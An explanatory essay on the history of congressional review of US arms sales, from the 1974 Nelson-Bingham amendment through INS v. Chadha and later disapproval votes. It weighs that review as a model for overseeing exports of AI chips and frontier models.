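# Congressional review of large arms sales as a model for overseeing exports of frontier AI: the Nelson-Bingham amendment and its dollar threshold

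## What does Congress review when the United States sells arms, and why is this proposed for AI?

The US President must notify Congress of a proposed large arms sale to another country and wait a fixed number of days before concluding it. During that time, Congress can pass a measure to stop the sale. The procedure began with the Nelson-Bingham amendment, Section 45 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1974. The current rules are in section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), the statute that governs US arms sales. In 2026 Congress took up a bill that would apply much the same procedure to exports of advanced AI chips. A similar question is whether Congress should review exports of AI models.

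The 1974 law let Congress block an arms sale by concurrent resolution, which both houses have to pass. A President who could hold a majority in either chamber could therefore expect the sale to go ahead. Some accounts mistakenly describe the law as a one-house veto, which would have let the House or the Senate block a sale alone.

### Whose power it is

Article I of the US Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". Congress has passed statutes that delegate decisions about what may leave the country to the president and executive departments. Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the executive is better placed to decide whether a particular item may go to a particular buyer, because the question is detailed and often urgent. Congress sets the policy and the limits. It has written four comprehensive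 statutes of this kind since 1949 for goods with both civil and military uses.

Opponents of congressional review of chip exports object that it intrudes on the President's foreign affairs powers under Article II. Khawam replies that the President's authority over exports comes from Congress's own statutes, and that Congress has put conditions on arms sales for fifty years without a court striking down the present arrangement. That is a good answer to the claim that Congress may not oversee exports at all, but it does not settle what form the oversight may take. In particular, it does not settle whether Congress can keep a power to block exports without presenting its decision to the President. The 1974 law tried to keep such a power, but today's law does not.

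### Two channels for arms

American weapons reach foreign buyers by two main routes, and the AECA covers both. In a foreign military sale, the US government sells to another government under a binding Letter of Offer and Acceptance, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, a part of the Pentagon, notifies Congress. In a direct commercial sale, an American company sells to the foreign buyer, and the State Department has to license the export. The State Department also notifies Congress, and the licence has to wait for Congress's review.

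In both channels the notice comes late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), a guide to the procedure by Congress's own research staff, the President submits a proposed sale only after deciding that he is prepared to go through with it. Congress is therefore reviewing a decision and not an application, and if it does nothing the sale proceeds. (It can still pass an ordinary law against a sale at any time until delivery, though by then there may be a signed contract to break.)

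Congress's review also covers some transfers and upgrades after the original sale. A buyer's plan to transfer American equipment to a third country can require a new notice. If an item becomes more capable or more sensitive before delivery than the original notice described, the President must report the change at least 45 days before the item ships, and a large enough upgrade counts as a new sale. The upgrade rule applies for ten years after the original notice.

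Officials show major sales to the committees in confidence before they send the formal notice, and a committee leader can ask for a delay at that stage. The President can skip the waiting period that follows the notice by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale.

### Threshold and review period

The formal procedure depends on a notification threshold and a review period. The threshold is the value, or sometimes the property, above which the executive must tell Congress of a transfer before completing it. The review period is the minimum number of days between that formal notice and the sale or licence going ahead.

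Suppose Indonesia wants to buy $20 million of missiles from the US government, and the missiles are what the AECA calls major defense equipment. The threshold for that class is $14 million, so the President must notify Congress, which then has 30 calendar days to review the sale. If the notice arrives on 1 March, the government cannot issue its letter of offer before 31 March. Days when Congress is in recess count toward the 30. A $13 million order for the same missiles would need no formal notice.

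If Japan placed the $20 million order, Congress would again receive no formal notice, because it has set easier terms for NATO and its members and for Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand. For this group, the threshold for major defence equipment is $25 million and the review period is 15 days. For other defence articles and services, the threshold is $50 million in general and $100 million for this group. For firearms sold under a commercial licence, it is only $1 million.

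Nearly all of these triggers are dollar amounts, but one exception is relevant to technology. The AECA requires similar notice, regardless of dollar value, when a US company agrees to give technical assistance or to license manufacturing abroad, as the Congressional Research Service notes in a footnote.

### The separate system for civil and military goods

The United States controls exports of AI chips as "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civil and military uses, rather than through either arms channel. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The bureau writes the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items. An exporter whose product is on the list may need a licence, depending on the destination, the buyer and the use.

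The Commerce Department can change export controls on AI chips quickly and without a vote in Congress. In January 2026 it dropped its presumption of denial for applications to send Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China and began reviewing them case by case. In November it tightened controls, extending licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand and citing the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, records that the department filed the November rule on the 16th and that it took effect on the 19th.

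Congress also receives notice of some exports controlled by the Commerce Department, which oversees dual-use goods. Some military equipment is now on the department's list, and the AECA's notice rules still apply to any of it that is major defense equipment. The department must also notify Congress before it issues certain licences for semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more. These duties apply to weapons under Commerce's control. No comparable duty applies to AI chips, a gap the 2026 bill addresses.

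Congress can also move goods from one regime to the other. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved their export licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, out of concern about technology reaching China. It could in principle do the same with chips, but the bill now before Congress leaves them with Commerce and adds a congressional review.

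### Three kinds of resolution

A review's usefulness depends on what Congress can do after it receives the notice. Congress uses three kinds of resolution, which differ in whether one or both chambers must pass them and whether the President can veto them.

| Kind | Who must pass it | Can the President veto it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple resolution | One house | No, it never reaches the President |
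| Concurrent resolution | Both houses | No, it never reaches the President |
| Joint resolution | Both houses | Yes, like any bill |

A simple resolution normally expresses an opinion. *S.Res. 598* (The Lobby News, 2026), which a senator submitted in February 2026, condemns President Trump's decision to allow exports of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and calls for its reversal. The exports could still go ahead if the Senate passed the resolution.

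A concurrent resolution ordinarily has no legal force, but the Nelson-Bingham amendment provided that an arms sale could not proceed if both houses adopted one. This was a legislative veto, a power for one or both houses to block an executive action without the President's signature. In the best-known attempt to use it, the House adopted a concurrent resolution on 14 October 1981 against President Reagan's plan to sell AWACS radar aircraft and other equipment to Saudi Arabia. Two weeks later, after Reagan had made written commitments about the sale, the Senate voted the resolution down. The House vote would have blocked the sale if the amendment had required only one house to object.

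Under the AECA, Congress can now block a sale only by joint resolution of disapproval, which the President can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. In 1986 both houses voted by wide margins to stop a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, and Reagan vetoed the resolution. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short. A President therefore needs the support of just over a third of one chamber to go ahead with a sale, whereas the 1974 procedure would have required a majority of one chamber. Under the present law, a sale also goes ahead if Congress does nothing. Congress could reverse this by requiring a joint resolution of approval, which both houses must pass and the President must sign before a transfer may happen.

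### Chips, weights and models

An AI chip is a processor designed to do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units, which were first made to draw images on screens, and the leading designers are the American companies Nvidia and AMD. The chips are used for training, in which a model is built by processing vast amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model runs to answer its users.

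Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. People write these large counts as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. A frontier model is among the most capable when it is released, but it can lose that label within months as more capable models come out.

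For export control, the difference between AI chips, model weights and remote access to a model is mostly physical. A chip is an object with a price and a destination, so it fits fairly well under rules written for missiles. Model weights are a file, and a company can keep that file in the United States while customers abroad use the model over the internet. In that case, it is not obvious that anything has left the country.

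### Why the comparison is live

The immediate cause was a series of reversals in US policy on chip sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip there, dropped the ban a few months later, and in December said it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200. That month Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require notice to Congress before such sales to adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) described this as a demand for "arms-sale style" oversight, and the bill's backers also compare it to the review of arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) states the principle that "Technologies that shift military power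 require congressional oversight", though it dates the review of arms sales from 1976, when it actually began in 1974. By 8 December 2026 the bill was part of the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg.

No bill is known that would do the same for models. Several bills and drafts from 2026 do concern models, but they hand new powers or duties to the executive:

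- A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
- Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
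- A House proposal would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models by querying them, and consider sanctions. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers that one.

Yet the executive has already treated a model as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). By the end of the month the department had withdrawn the requirement in full, while reserving the right to revisit it (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026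 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A $14 million missile sale to most countries would have required a formal notice to Congress and a month's wait. The department imposed and withdrew Anthropic's licence requirement in less time than that, and Congress had no procedure for reviewing either decision.

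## What did the Nelson-Bingham amendment require, and what replaced its veto?

Before 1974 a President could sell weapons to another government without telling Congress in advance. Under the Foreign Military Sales Act of 1968, Congress controlled U.S. government credit to foreign buyers and received a report twice a year on significant sales. It had also put ceilings on transfers to Africa and Latin America. Otherwise the President could decide on sales alone, according to *The Arms Export Control Act and Congressional Codetermination over Arms Sales*, a law review comment by Tompa (1986). Limits on credit did little to restrain sales to buyers who could pay cash, such as the Persian Gulf oil producers whose purchases alarmed Congress.

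President Nixon secretly decided to sell advanced weapons to Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Americans learned of the Gulf sales in 1973 from a report by the news agency Agence France-Presse. When reporters asked about it, the State Department's spokesman confirmed an agreement in principle to sell Phantom fighters to Saudi Arabia and talks on a very large deal with Kuwait. Senator Gaylord Nelson, a Democrat from Wisconsin, recounted this on the Senate floor in 1974 to show that Congress often depended on the press for news of arms sales.

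Nelson objected to the scale of the trade as well as the secrecy. He spoke of a "tremendous increase" in government arms sales, and the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) also traces the amendment to concern about how fast sales were growing. Two years later Congress tried to cap them at $9 billion a year. The Vietnam War was behind Nelson's concern. Advanced weapons need American technicians to keep them running, and he thought that sending both to a trouble spot was the first step towards a new military commitment. If he was right, a large arms sale was a foreign policy decision, and Congress ought to have a say before the President made it.

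Nelson first tried in 1973. No committee would sponsor his proposal, so he offered it on the Senate floor, where it passed by 44 votes to 43. That version would have let one house veto a sale alone. Representative Jonathan Bingham, a New York Democrat, offered a similar amendment in the House and lost. Negotiators from the two chambers met to agree on a common text during the Yom Kippur War, while the United States was flying arms to Israel, and decided not to restrain the President. In 1974 Nelson returned with a version that required both houses to object. It passed both chambers without support from the congressional leadership and despite the threat of a presidential veto. President Ford signed it on 30 December 1974 as part of a foreign aid act.

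### The text of section 45

Section 45 of Public Law 93-559 rewrote part of the 1968 act to require a quarterly report and advance notice of large sales.

The quarterly report covered government sales of every size. The President had to list every letter of offer still open and every offer accepted so far that fiscal year. He also had to give the total credits and loan guarantees for each country, with a projection for the next quarter. This reporting requirement did not give Congress the power to block anything.

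Advance notice worked as follows:

1. The duty applied to any letter of offer worth $25 million or more for defence articles or services under the act. According to Tompa, Nelson picked that figure because it was the price of one squadron of F-5Es, a popular export fighter.
2. Before issuing the letter, the President had to send a statement to the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.
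3. The statement had to give the buyer, the dollar amount, a brief description of the article or service, the branch of the US armed forces making the offer, and the date of the offer.
4. Congress then had 20 calendar days from receiving the statement to adopt a concurrent resolution objecting to the sale. If it did, the President could not issue the letter.
5. The veto did not apply if the President certified in the statement that an emergency required the sale in the national security interests of the United States.

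Some details of the drafting mattered later. The duty covered only sales "under this Act", which meant sales by the US government, whether the buyer paid cash or borrowed. An American company could export the same equipment under a commercial licence without any notice to Congress. From the five items in the statement, Congress would learn who was buying what and for how much, but not why the President wanted to sell or how the sale might affect the buyer's neighbours.

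In 1974 the President only had to certify that an emergency existed to use the emergency exception. Congress later added the duty Tompa describes, to justify the emergency in detail. The certification went inside the statement to Congress, so in an emergency Congress lost its veto but still received the information in the statement.

Counting the review period in calendar days also gave the President an advantage. On 11 December, the House was working from a text that allowed 20 "legislative days" (Congressional Record, *Title V*, 1974). Legislative days count only when a chamber is meeting, so a recess would have paused the review period, whereas calendar days continue through a recess. In 1975 the Ford administration planned to notify Congress of a missile sale to Jordan just before the summer recess, which would have used up much of the review period while members were away. Section 45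 also lacked a fast procedure for bringing a resolution to a vote, so a committee could defeat one by holding it for 20 days.

### Why people call it a one-house veto

Section 45 required "a concurrent resolution" of "the Congress", and the House's draft of December 1974 also required a concurrent resolution, so neither text let one house block a sale alone. The mistaken label of a one-house veto probably comes partly from Nelson's own 1973 proposal, which did give the veto to a single house. Congress was also writing both kinds of veto into law at the time, which may have added to the confusion.

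| Law | Decision under review | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation law of 1932 | President Hoover's plans to reorganise the government | Either house |
| Immigration and Nationality Act (1952) | Letting a deportable foreigner stay | Either house |
| War Powers Resolution (1973) | Keeping US forces in hostilities abroad | Both houses |
| Impoundment Control Act (1974) | Delaying spending that Congress had approved | Either house |
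| Foreign Assistance Act of 1974, section 42 | Use of a $100 million Middle East fund | Both houses |
| Foreign Assistance Act of 1974, section 45 | Government arms sales of $25 million or more | Both houses |

When the bill reached Ford's desk, his advisers distinguished overrides by both houses from overrides by one. In the White House's *Enrolled Bill Report S. 3394 Foreign Assistance Act of 1974* (1974), which collects their advice on whether to sign it, the budget office described sections 42 and 45 as overrides by concurrent resolution. It added that Ford had recently approved several bills with comparable provisions "as well as one-House overrides", including the Trade Act of 1974.

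The same file shows that lawyers in the executive branch doubted the veto from the start. The Justice Department advised that the Constitution did not permit Congress to review executive action by concurrent resolution. The State Department suggested that Ford make clear he was not accepting Congress's right to take back delegated authority by any means less formal than passing a law. The Defense Department also wanted a constitutional objection in the signing statement. But no department recommended that Ford refuse to sign the bill, which authorised about $2.7 billion in foreign aid. The draft signing statement in the file contains complaints about Indochina, Turkey, Chile and food aid but does not mention the legislative veto.

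### Ford's veto and the 1976 act

The new procedure soon disappointed its supporters. Tompa lists their complaints: the executive kept many notices classified, 20 days was too short, a lot of sales fell below $25 million, and the law did not cover commercial sales. Congress also received the notice too late, when the sale was virtually complete and its terms were hard to change.

Congress answered with a much more ambitious bill, S. 2662. It lengthened the review period to 30 days, extended the veto to commercial sales and to transfers from one foreign country to another, and put a $9 billion annual ceiling on arms exports. The House Committee on International Relations' *International Security Assistance Act of 1976* (1976), a report on the House's version, describes a further limit of 40 per cent on combat equipment's share of that total. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger objected that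 the executive already judged each sale on its merits, and he gave the committee a long list of the questions officials asked. The committee agreed that the questions were good but thought them "no substitute for consultation with Congress".

Ford vetoed the bill on 7 May 1976. Much of his message, *Veto—S. 2662* (White House, 1976), concerns policy, including the ceiling, the human rights conditions and trade with Vietnam. He also made two constitutional arguments against the concurrent resolutions.

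His first objection was procedural. Under the Constitution, a resolution with the force of law must go to the President, and if he rejects it, two-thirds of each house must pass it again. A concurrent resolution against an arms sale would have that force without either step. Congress would be forbidding a sale that its own statute allowed, without amending the statute.

Ford's other argument was about the separation of powers. He accepted that Congress could pass a law to authorise or prohibit arms contracts and export licences. But in his view it could not help decide whether to sign a particular lawful contract, because that was carrying out the law, which is the executive's job. This argument would count against congressional participation in individual sales even if the procedural defect were fixed.

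The Senate Foreign Relations Committee had already prepared a reply. It argued that the President gets his chance to use the veto when Congress sends him the bill that creates the procedure. Once the bill becomes law, the committee said, a later resolution takes its force from that law, so Congress is acting under legislation rather than making it. This argument has some merit, since executive agencies also make binding decisions under earlier statutes without sending them to the President for signature. But a President who signs such a bill, or whose predecessor signed it, loses his veto over every later decision that Congress makes under it.

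Congress could not override Ford's veto. The Senate had passed the final bill by 51 votes to 35 and the House by 215 to 185, which left supporters seven votes short of two-thirds in the Senate and 52 short in the House. The committees wrote a milder replacement within days, and it passed the Senate by 62 to 18, as Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 890* records. It became Public Law 94-329, the International Security Assistance and Arms Export Control Act of 1976, dated 30 June.

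The new law gave the Arms Export Control Act its name and kept a good deal of what Congress had wanted on notice and timing:

- The review period for government sales rose from 20 to 30 calendar days.
- The President had to notify Congress of major defense equipment worth $7 million or more, while the $25 million threshold remained for other articles and services.
- The notice had to analyse the sale, including what the weapon could do, how the sale would affect the buyer and US military readiness, and how many Americans the buyer would need to service the equipment.
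- Concurrent resolutions against a sale received a faster route through the Senate, so that a committee could no longer kill one simply by keeping it.

In exchange, Congress gave up most of the new vetoes. It required notice of commercial sales but did not give itself the power to block them by concurrent resolution. The $9 billion ceiling became a statement that sales should not exceed current levels. Congress also replaced the concurrent resolution for cutting off aid on human rights grounds with a joint resolution, which the President can veto, ten years before it made the same change for arms sales. It kept only the Nelson-Bingham veto over government sales, and Ford reserved his position on whether that veto was constitutional.

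Between 1977 and 1981, Congress restored the veto powers it had given up, adding concurrent-resolution vetoes over transfers between foreign countries, commercial sales and leases of equipment. Presidents Carter and Reagan had both supported legislative vetoes earlier but objected to them once in office. No arms sale brought the dispute to court, because no concurrent resolution against a sale ever passed both houses.

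### *INS v. Chadha*

A deportation case settled whether legislative vetoes were constitutional. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a foreign student, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. The Justice Department suspended his deportation, which would have let him stay. The Immigration and Nationality Act allowed either house of Congress to cancel such a decision, and in December 1975 the House of Representatives did so for Chadha and five other people, without a recorded vote. The Senate played no part, and the resolution did not go to the President. Chadha won in an appeals court in 1980, and on 23 June 1983 the Supreme Court upheld that ruling by seven votes to two.

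Article I of the Constitution requires both houses of Congress to pass legislation (bicameralism) and send it to the President (presentment). The Court therefore had to decide whether the House was legislating when it cancelled the suspension of Chadha's deportation. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the Court, concluded that it was, because the resolution changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress. Without it, Chadha would have stayed in the country, and the Attorney General would have had no duty to deport him.

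Burger also pointed out that the Constitution lists the occasions on which one house may act alone. The House can impeach an official, and the Senate can try an impeachment, confirm appointments and approve treaties. The list does not include overruling the Attorney General on a deportation. According to *Revisiting the Legislative Veto Issue*, a 1986 article by Mortsolf, a professor at the Pentagon's school for officials who manage arms sales, Burger conceded that the full procedure could look clumsy and inefficient. But he said nobody had found a better way to preserve freedom.

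Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling. He thought the House had acted like a court by deciding whether particular people met a legal standard. If the majority had ruled on that ground, the Nelson-Bingham veto might have survived for a while, because objecting to an arms sale is a policy choice, not a judgment about a person's rights.

Justice Byron White's dissent is the best defence of the legislative veto to come out of the case. He argued that modern government depends on Congress delegating broad powers, and that without a veto Congress would have to either write impossibly detailed statutes or hand its lawmaking power to the executive with no check. White also thought the majority was inconsistent, because agencies make rules with the force of law every day without sending them through both houses or to the President. He saw no reason why Congress could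 delegate that much power but not keep the smaller power of a veto.

White also argued that the executive, the House and the Senate all had to accept a change in a deportable foreigner's status, just as they would for a bill. The foreigner could stay permanently only if the Attorney General suspended the deportation and neither house objected. The argument fits arms sales less well, because under the 1974 law the executive and one house were enough for a sale to go ahead. On White's reasoning, the one-house veto that Nelson proposed in 1973 would have been easier to defend than the two-house veto that Congress enacted.

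On 6 July 1983, two weeks after striking down the one-house veto in *Chadha*, the Supreme Court also rejected a two-house veto. The Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act of 1980 had let Congress veto the commission's rules by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution meets the requirement of bicameralism because both chambers pass it, but it fails on presentment because it never goes to the President. The justices affirmed a lower court's decision against that veto without hearing argument or writing a full opinion. They have never ruled on the arms sales veto itself, but it also relied on a concurrent resolution and so had the same defect. Mortsolf counts more than 350 legislative veto provisions that Congress had passed by 1983, in over 200 statutes.

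### What remained of the arms sales law

Congress had given the President power to sell arms and had kept a veto over how he used it, so striking out the veto raised the question of whether the power was void too. This is a question of severability, meaning whether the rest of a statute can stand once a court removes part of it. In *Chadha* the majority held that the immigration veto was severable. Justice William Rehnquist, the other dissenter, doubted that Congress would have granted the underlying power without it.

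Senator Robert Byrd said the ruling left two possibilities for arms sales. If the veto was separable from the rest of the statute, the President could make any arms transfer he chose and Congress would have no role, but if it was not, the entire statute was invalid and the President could not sell arms at all. Byrd overstated the first possibility, since Congress could still pass a law against a sale, but he was right that the Court had upset a bargain in which the President could sell arms subject to a congressional veto.

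No court ruled on whether the vetoes were valid. In July 1983 Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration considered them invalid but the duties to report and wait still in force. Both branches acted as though this were correct. Byrd proposed requiring a joint resolution of approval for sales of $200 million or more, which the administration opposed.

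Congress meanwhile began using joint resolutions against arms sales, but the AECA's fast procedures applied only to concurrent resolutions. This hardly mattered in the House, where the Rules Committee can bring a measure to the floor quickly. In the Senate, however, opponents could filibuster a joint resolution, prolonging debate to prevent a vote.

Public Law 99-247 dealt with both problems. The Senate passed it on 19 December 1985, the House passed it on 3 February 1986, and Reagan signed it on 12 February. It replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution of disapproval for government sales, commercial sales and leases. To block a transfer between foreign countries, it required a law prohibiting the transfer, which has the same effect. It also gave joint resolutions the faster procedure that concurrent resolutions already had. Senator Alan Cranston told his colleagues that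 the bill amounted to "a one-word change in law" and was not controversial.

As Mortsolf points out, Congress could pass a joint resolution without the AECA. The act now gives Congress advance notice, some time to react and a quicker path to a vote. These are useful, but blocking a sale still requires an ordinary law, which the President can veto.

### How many votes it takes

Under the 1974 procedure, the President could save a sale by denying his opponents a majority in just one chamber. If all 100 senators voted, he needed 50 of them, because a tied resolution fails unless the Vice President votes for it. If all 435 House members voted, he needed 218.

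The president can also veto a joint resolution blocking a sale, and only a two-thirds vote in each house can override him. That takes 67 votes in a full Senate and 290 in a full House, so either 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto and let the sale proceed.

| Chamber, with every member voting | Votes the President needed under the 1974 procedure | Votes he needs now to sustain a veto |
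|---|---|---|
| Senate | 50 of 100 | 34 of 100 |
| House | 218 of 435 | 146 of 435 |

Under either system, the President needs enough votes in only one chamber to save a sale. The change therefore matters when opponents of a sale have a majority in both houses but lack two-thirds in at least one. In the Senate, for instance, 51 to 66 votes used to be enough for that chamber's part in blocking a sale, but they are no longer enough if the President vetoes the resolution.

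The 1986 missile sale to Saudi Arabia fell into this range. The Senate voted against it by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62, which would have blocked the sale under the 1974 procedure. Under the new one, Reagan could veto the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. It would have had enough votes if all 73 senators had opposed the sale again.

The extra steps also take time. Reagan's administration notified Congress of that sale on 8 April. Both houses had voted by 7 May, the 29th day, but Reagan did not veto the measure until 21 May, and the Senate did not hold its override vote until 5 June, 58 days after the notice. Opponents can therefore win both votes within a 30-day review period and still be weeks away from having a law when it expires.

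### Loss of control, or a return to ordinary lawmaking?

Critics say the 1986 change kept the paperwork of the 1974 law but took away Congress's real control over arms sales, because a President who has proposed a sale will probably veto any resolution against it. Democracy Journal's *Rebalancing National Security* makes this argument, citing President Trump's successful veto of a resolution against the sale of bombs and missiles for use in the war in Yemen.

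Tompa took the opposite view in 1986. He thought the attempt to make Congress an equal partner in arms sales had never worked as intended, and that Congress did well to return to a broad delegation with ordinary oversight. Secretary of State George Shultz had said something similar at his confirmation hearing in 1982. He wanted Congress to give the executive policy guidance and then supervise it, without taking a direct part in carrying out the laws it passed. This view has some support in the record, since Congress never completed a veto of an arms sale in the eight and a half years when the statute allowed one.

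But the threat of a veto could still put pressure on a president, even though Congress blocked no sales before 1983. Even after Reagan made written commitments on the AWACS sale in 1981, the Senate rejected the resolution by only 52 votes to 48, and three senators changing sides would have blocked the sale. Under the present rule, he would have needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto of the resolution and already had many more, so he would have had much less reason to offer anything.

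Describing the change as a return to ordinary lawmaking is right about the procedure but less convincing about the balance of power. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and over government property, including the government's own weapons. Ordinarily, a President who wants a new power in these areas has to persuade both houses to grant it. With arms sales, Congress had already granted the power, on the understanding that a majority in both houses could stop him from using it in a particular case. After *Chadha*, the President kept the power without that condition. Congress could have responded by narrowing the grant, or by accepting Byrd's proposal for the largest sales. Instead, it left the President's power as it was and relied on a joint resolution that he could veto.

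## Has congressional review stopped or changed arms sales?

Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, under either the 1974 procedure or the present one. But several times, while Congress was considering such a resolution, presidents have changed a sale, postponed it or made promises about it. It is much harder to know how often presidents drop a sale before it becomes public.

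### How far the resolutions got

The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2024) has the fullest count, up to 21 November 2024. It lists 171 concurrent resolutions introduced between 1975 and 1981, and 127 joint resolutions introduced from 1985 onwards. Nine in ten of these 298 resolutions concerned sales by the US government rather than by companies.

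The total of 171 resolutions exaggerates the number of disputes. On a single day, 7 September 1976, senators introduced 61 concurrent resolutions, some of them duplicates, objecting to sales that ranged from bombs for Israel to missiles for Norway. Committees released only three of the 171. In May 1978 the Senate voted 54 to 44 to reject one about a package of fighter aircraft for Egypt, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Only the AWACS resolution of 1981 reached a vote in both chambers.

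The joint resolutions did slightly better:

| What happened to it | Number of joint resolutions |
|---|---|
| Became law | 1 |
| Passed both houses, then vetoed | 5 |
| Passed the Senate only | 19 |
| Passed the House only | 1 |
| Passed neither house | 101 |

The one resolution that became law concerned arms for Jordan. The Senate passed it by 97 to 1 in October 1985, and it led President Reagan to postpone a major sale until at least early 1986. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a delay, not a block. Reagan issued one of the five vetoes in 1986, over the Saudi missiles. President George H. W. Bush vetoed a resolution in 1989 about developing the FSX fighter with Japan, and the Senate again fell one vote short of an override, 66 to 34. The other three vetoes, and all 19 resolutions that passed only the Senate, came from one dispute in 2019. Members introduced no joint resolutions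 between October 1992 and July 2006.

Most of the recent votes have been in the Senate, because a single senator can force one there. The Foreign Relations Committee has 10 calendar days to report on a resolution. After that, any senator who favours it can move to remove it from the committee, and the Senate may debate that motion for no more than an hour. (For government sales to NATO members and the other favoured buyers, the wait is five days.) The AECA gives House members no such motion, so the House Foreign Affairs Committee can decline to act on a resolution, and usually does.

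### Sales that went ahead on different terms

The first major test came in 1975, over a proposed sale of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles and shoulder-fired Redeye missiles to Jordan. A senator introduced a concurrent resolution about the sale on 11 July, but neither house voted on it. President Ford's administration withdrew its notice that summer and sent a new one in September, with an assurance that Jordan would install the Hawk batteries in fixed positions, where they could defend its cities and bases but could not travel with an army. Jordan still received the missiles, but Congress had limited how it could use the Hawks.

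The 1981 sale of AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia was a closer contest. The package also included refuelling planes, Sidewinder air-to-air missiles and extra fuel tanks for F-15 fighters. The House objected by 301 votes to 111, but Reagan won narrowly in the Senate after making written commitments about protecting the radar aircraft's technology, sharing their data and limiting where they would fly. In 1985 Congress made these commitments a legal condition of delivery by requiring the President to certify beforehand that they had been met.

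In 1986 Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon anti-ship missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the shoulder-fired Stinger missile. Congress passed a resolution against the sale. On the day he vetoed it, Reagan wrote to Senate majority leader Robert Dole that he would leave out the Stingers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the sale of the Sidewinders and Harpoons went ahead after the Senate failed to override the veto.

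The Senate's two votes give some idea of how much effect that letter had. Even if all five senators who missed the first vote sided with Reagan in the second, at least seven of the sale's 73 opponents must have changed sides. Reagan had no votes to spare. He surely put other kinds of pressure on them, so the Stingers may not explain all seven changes.

A sale can also fall through after the Senate has declined to oppose it. In March 2016 the Senate voted 71 to 24 to set aside a resolution against selling F-16 fighters to Pakistan. But members of Congress objected to letting Pakistan use American military aid to buy the planes, and the State Department told Pakistan to pay for them itself. Pakistan did not accept the offer in time, and the offer expired in late May. Congress's control over aid seems to have mattered more here than its review of the sale.

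### The 22 emergency transfers of 2019

On 24 May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used the emergency waiver to skip the review period for 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Seven senators from both parties responded by introducing 22 resolutions, one to block each transfer.

On 20 June the Senate passed all of them, two by 53 to 45 and the other twenty together by 51 to 45. The House took up only three, passing two by 238 to 190 and the third by 237 to 190. President Trump vetoed all three on 24 July. Five days later the Senate voted 45 to 40, 45 to 39 and 46 to 41 to override him, but each majority was at least eleven votes short of the required two-thirds.

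The 1974 procedure would not have stopped these three transfers, even though majorities in both houses opposed them. The Nelson-Bingham veto also did not apply when the President certified an emergency, so Pompeo's declaration would have kept Congress from blocking the transfers by concurrent resolution.

One of the transfers looks odd as an emergency because it included an agreement to make parts for Paveway guided bombs in Saudi Arabia, and setting up production abroad is a slow way to supply an army. But the AECA does not define an emergency, and the President can go ahead without anyone else accepting his justification.

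### The votes on Israel

Since 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has repeatedly used the Senate's procedure to force votes on arms for Israel. In November 2024 the Senate rejected three of his resolutions, by 79 to 18, 78 to 19 and 80 to 17. It rejected more in 2025. On 15 April 2026 it voted on two further sales, and the opposition had grown a good deal:

| Sale | Value | For blocking it | Against |
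|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar D9 bulldozers | $295 million | 40 | 59 |
| 12,000 thousand-pound bombs | $151.8 million | 36 | 63 |

Fox News (2026) reported that 27 Democrats voted for such a resolution the previous time. Every Republican voted against both resolutions in April, according to AP's *Senate rejects effort to halt arms sales to Israel* (2026). Forty votes is still ten short of a majority of those voting and 26 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

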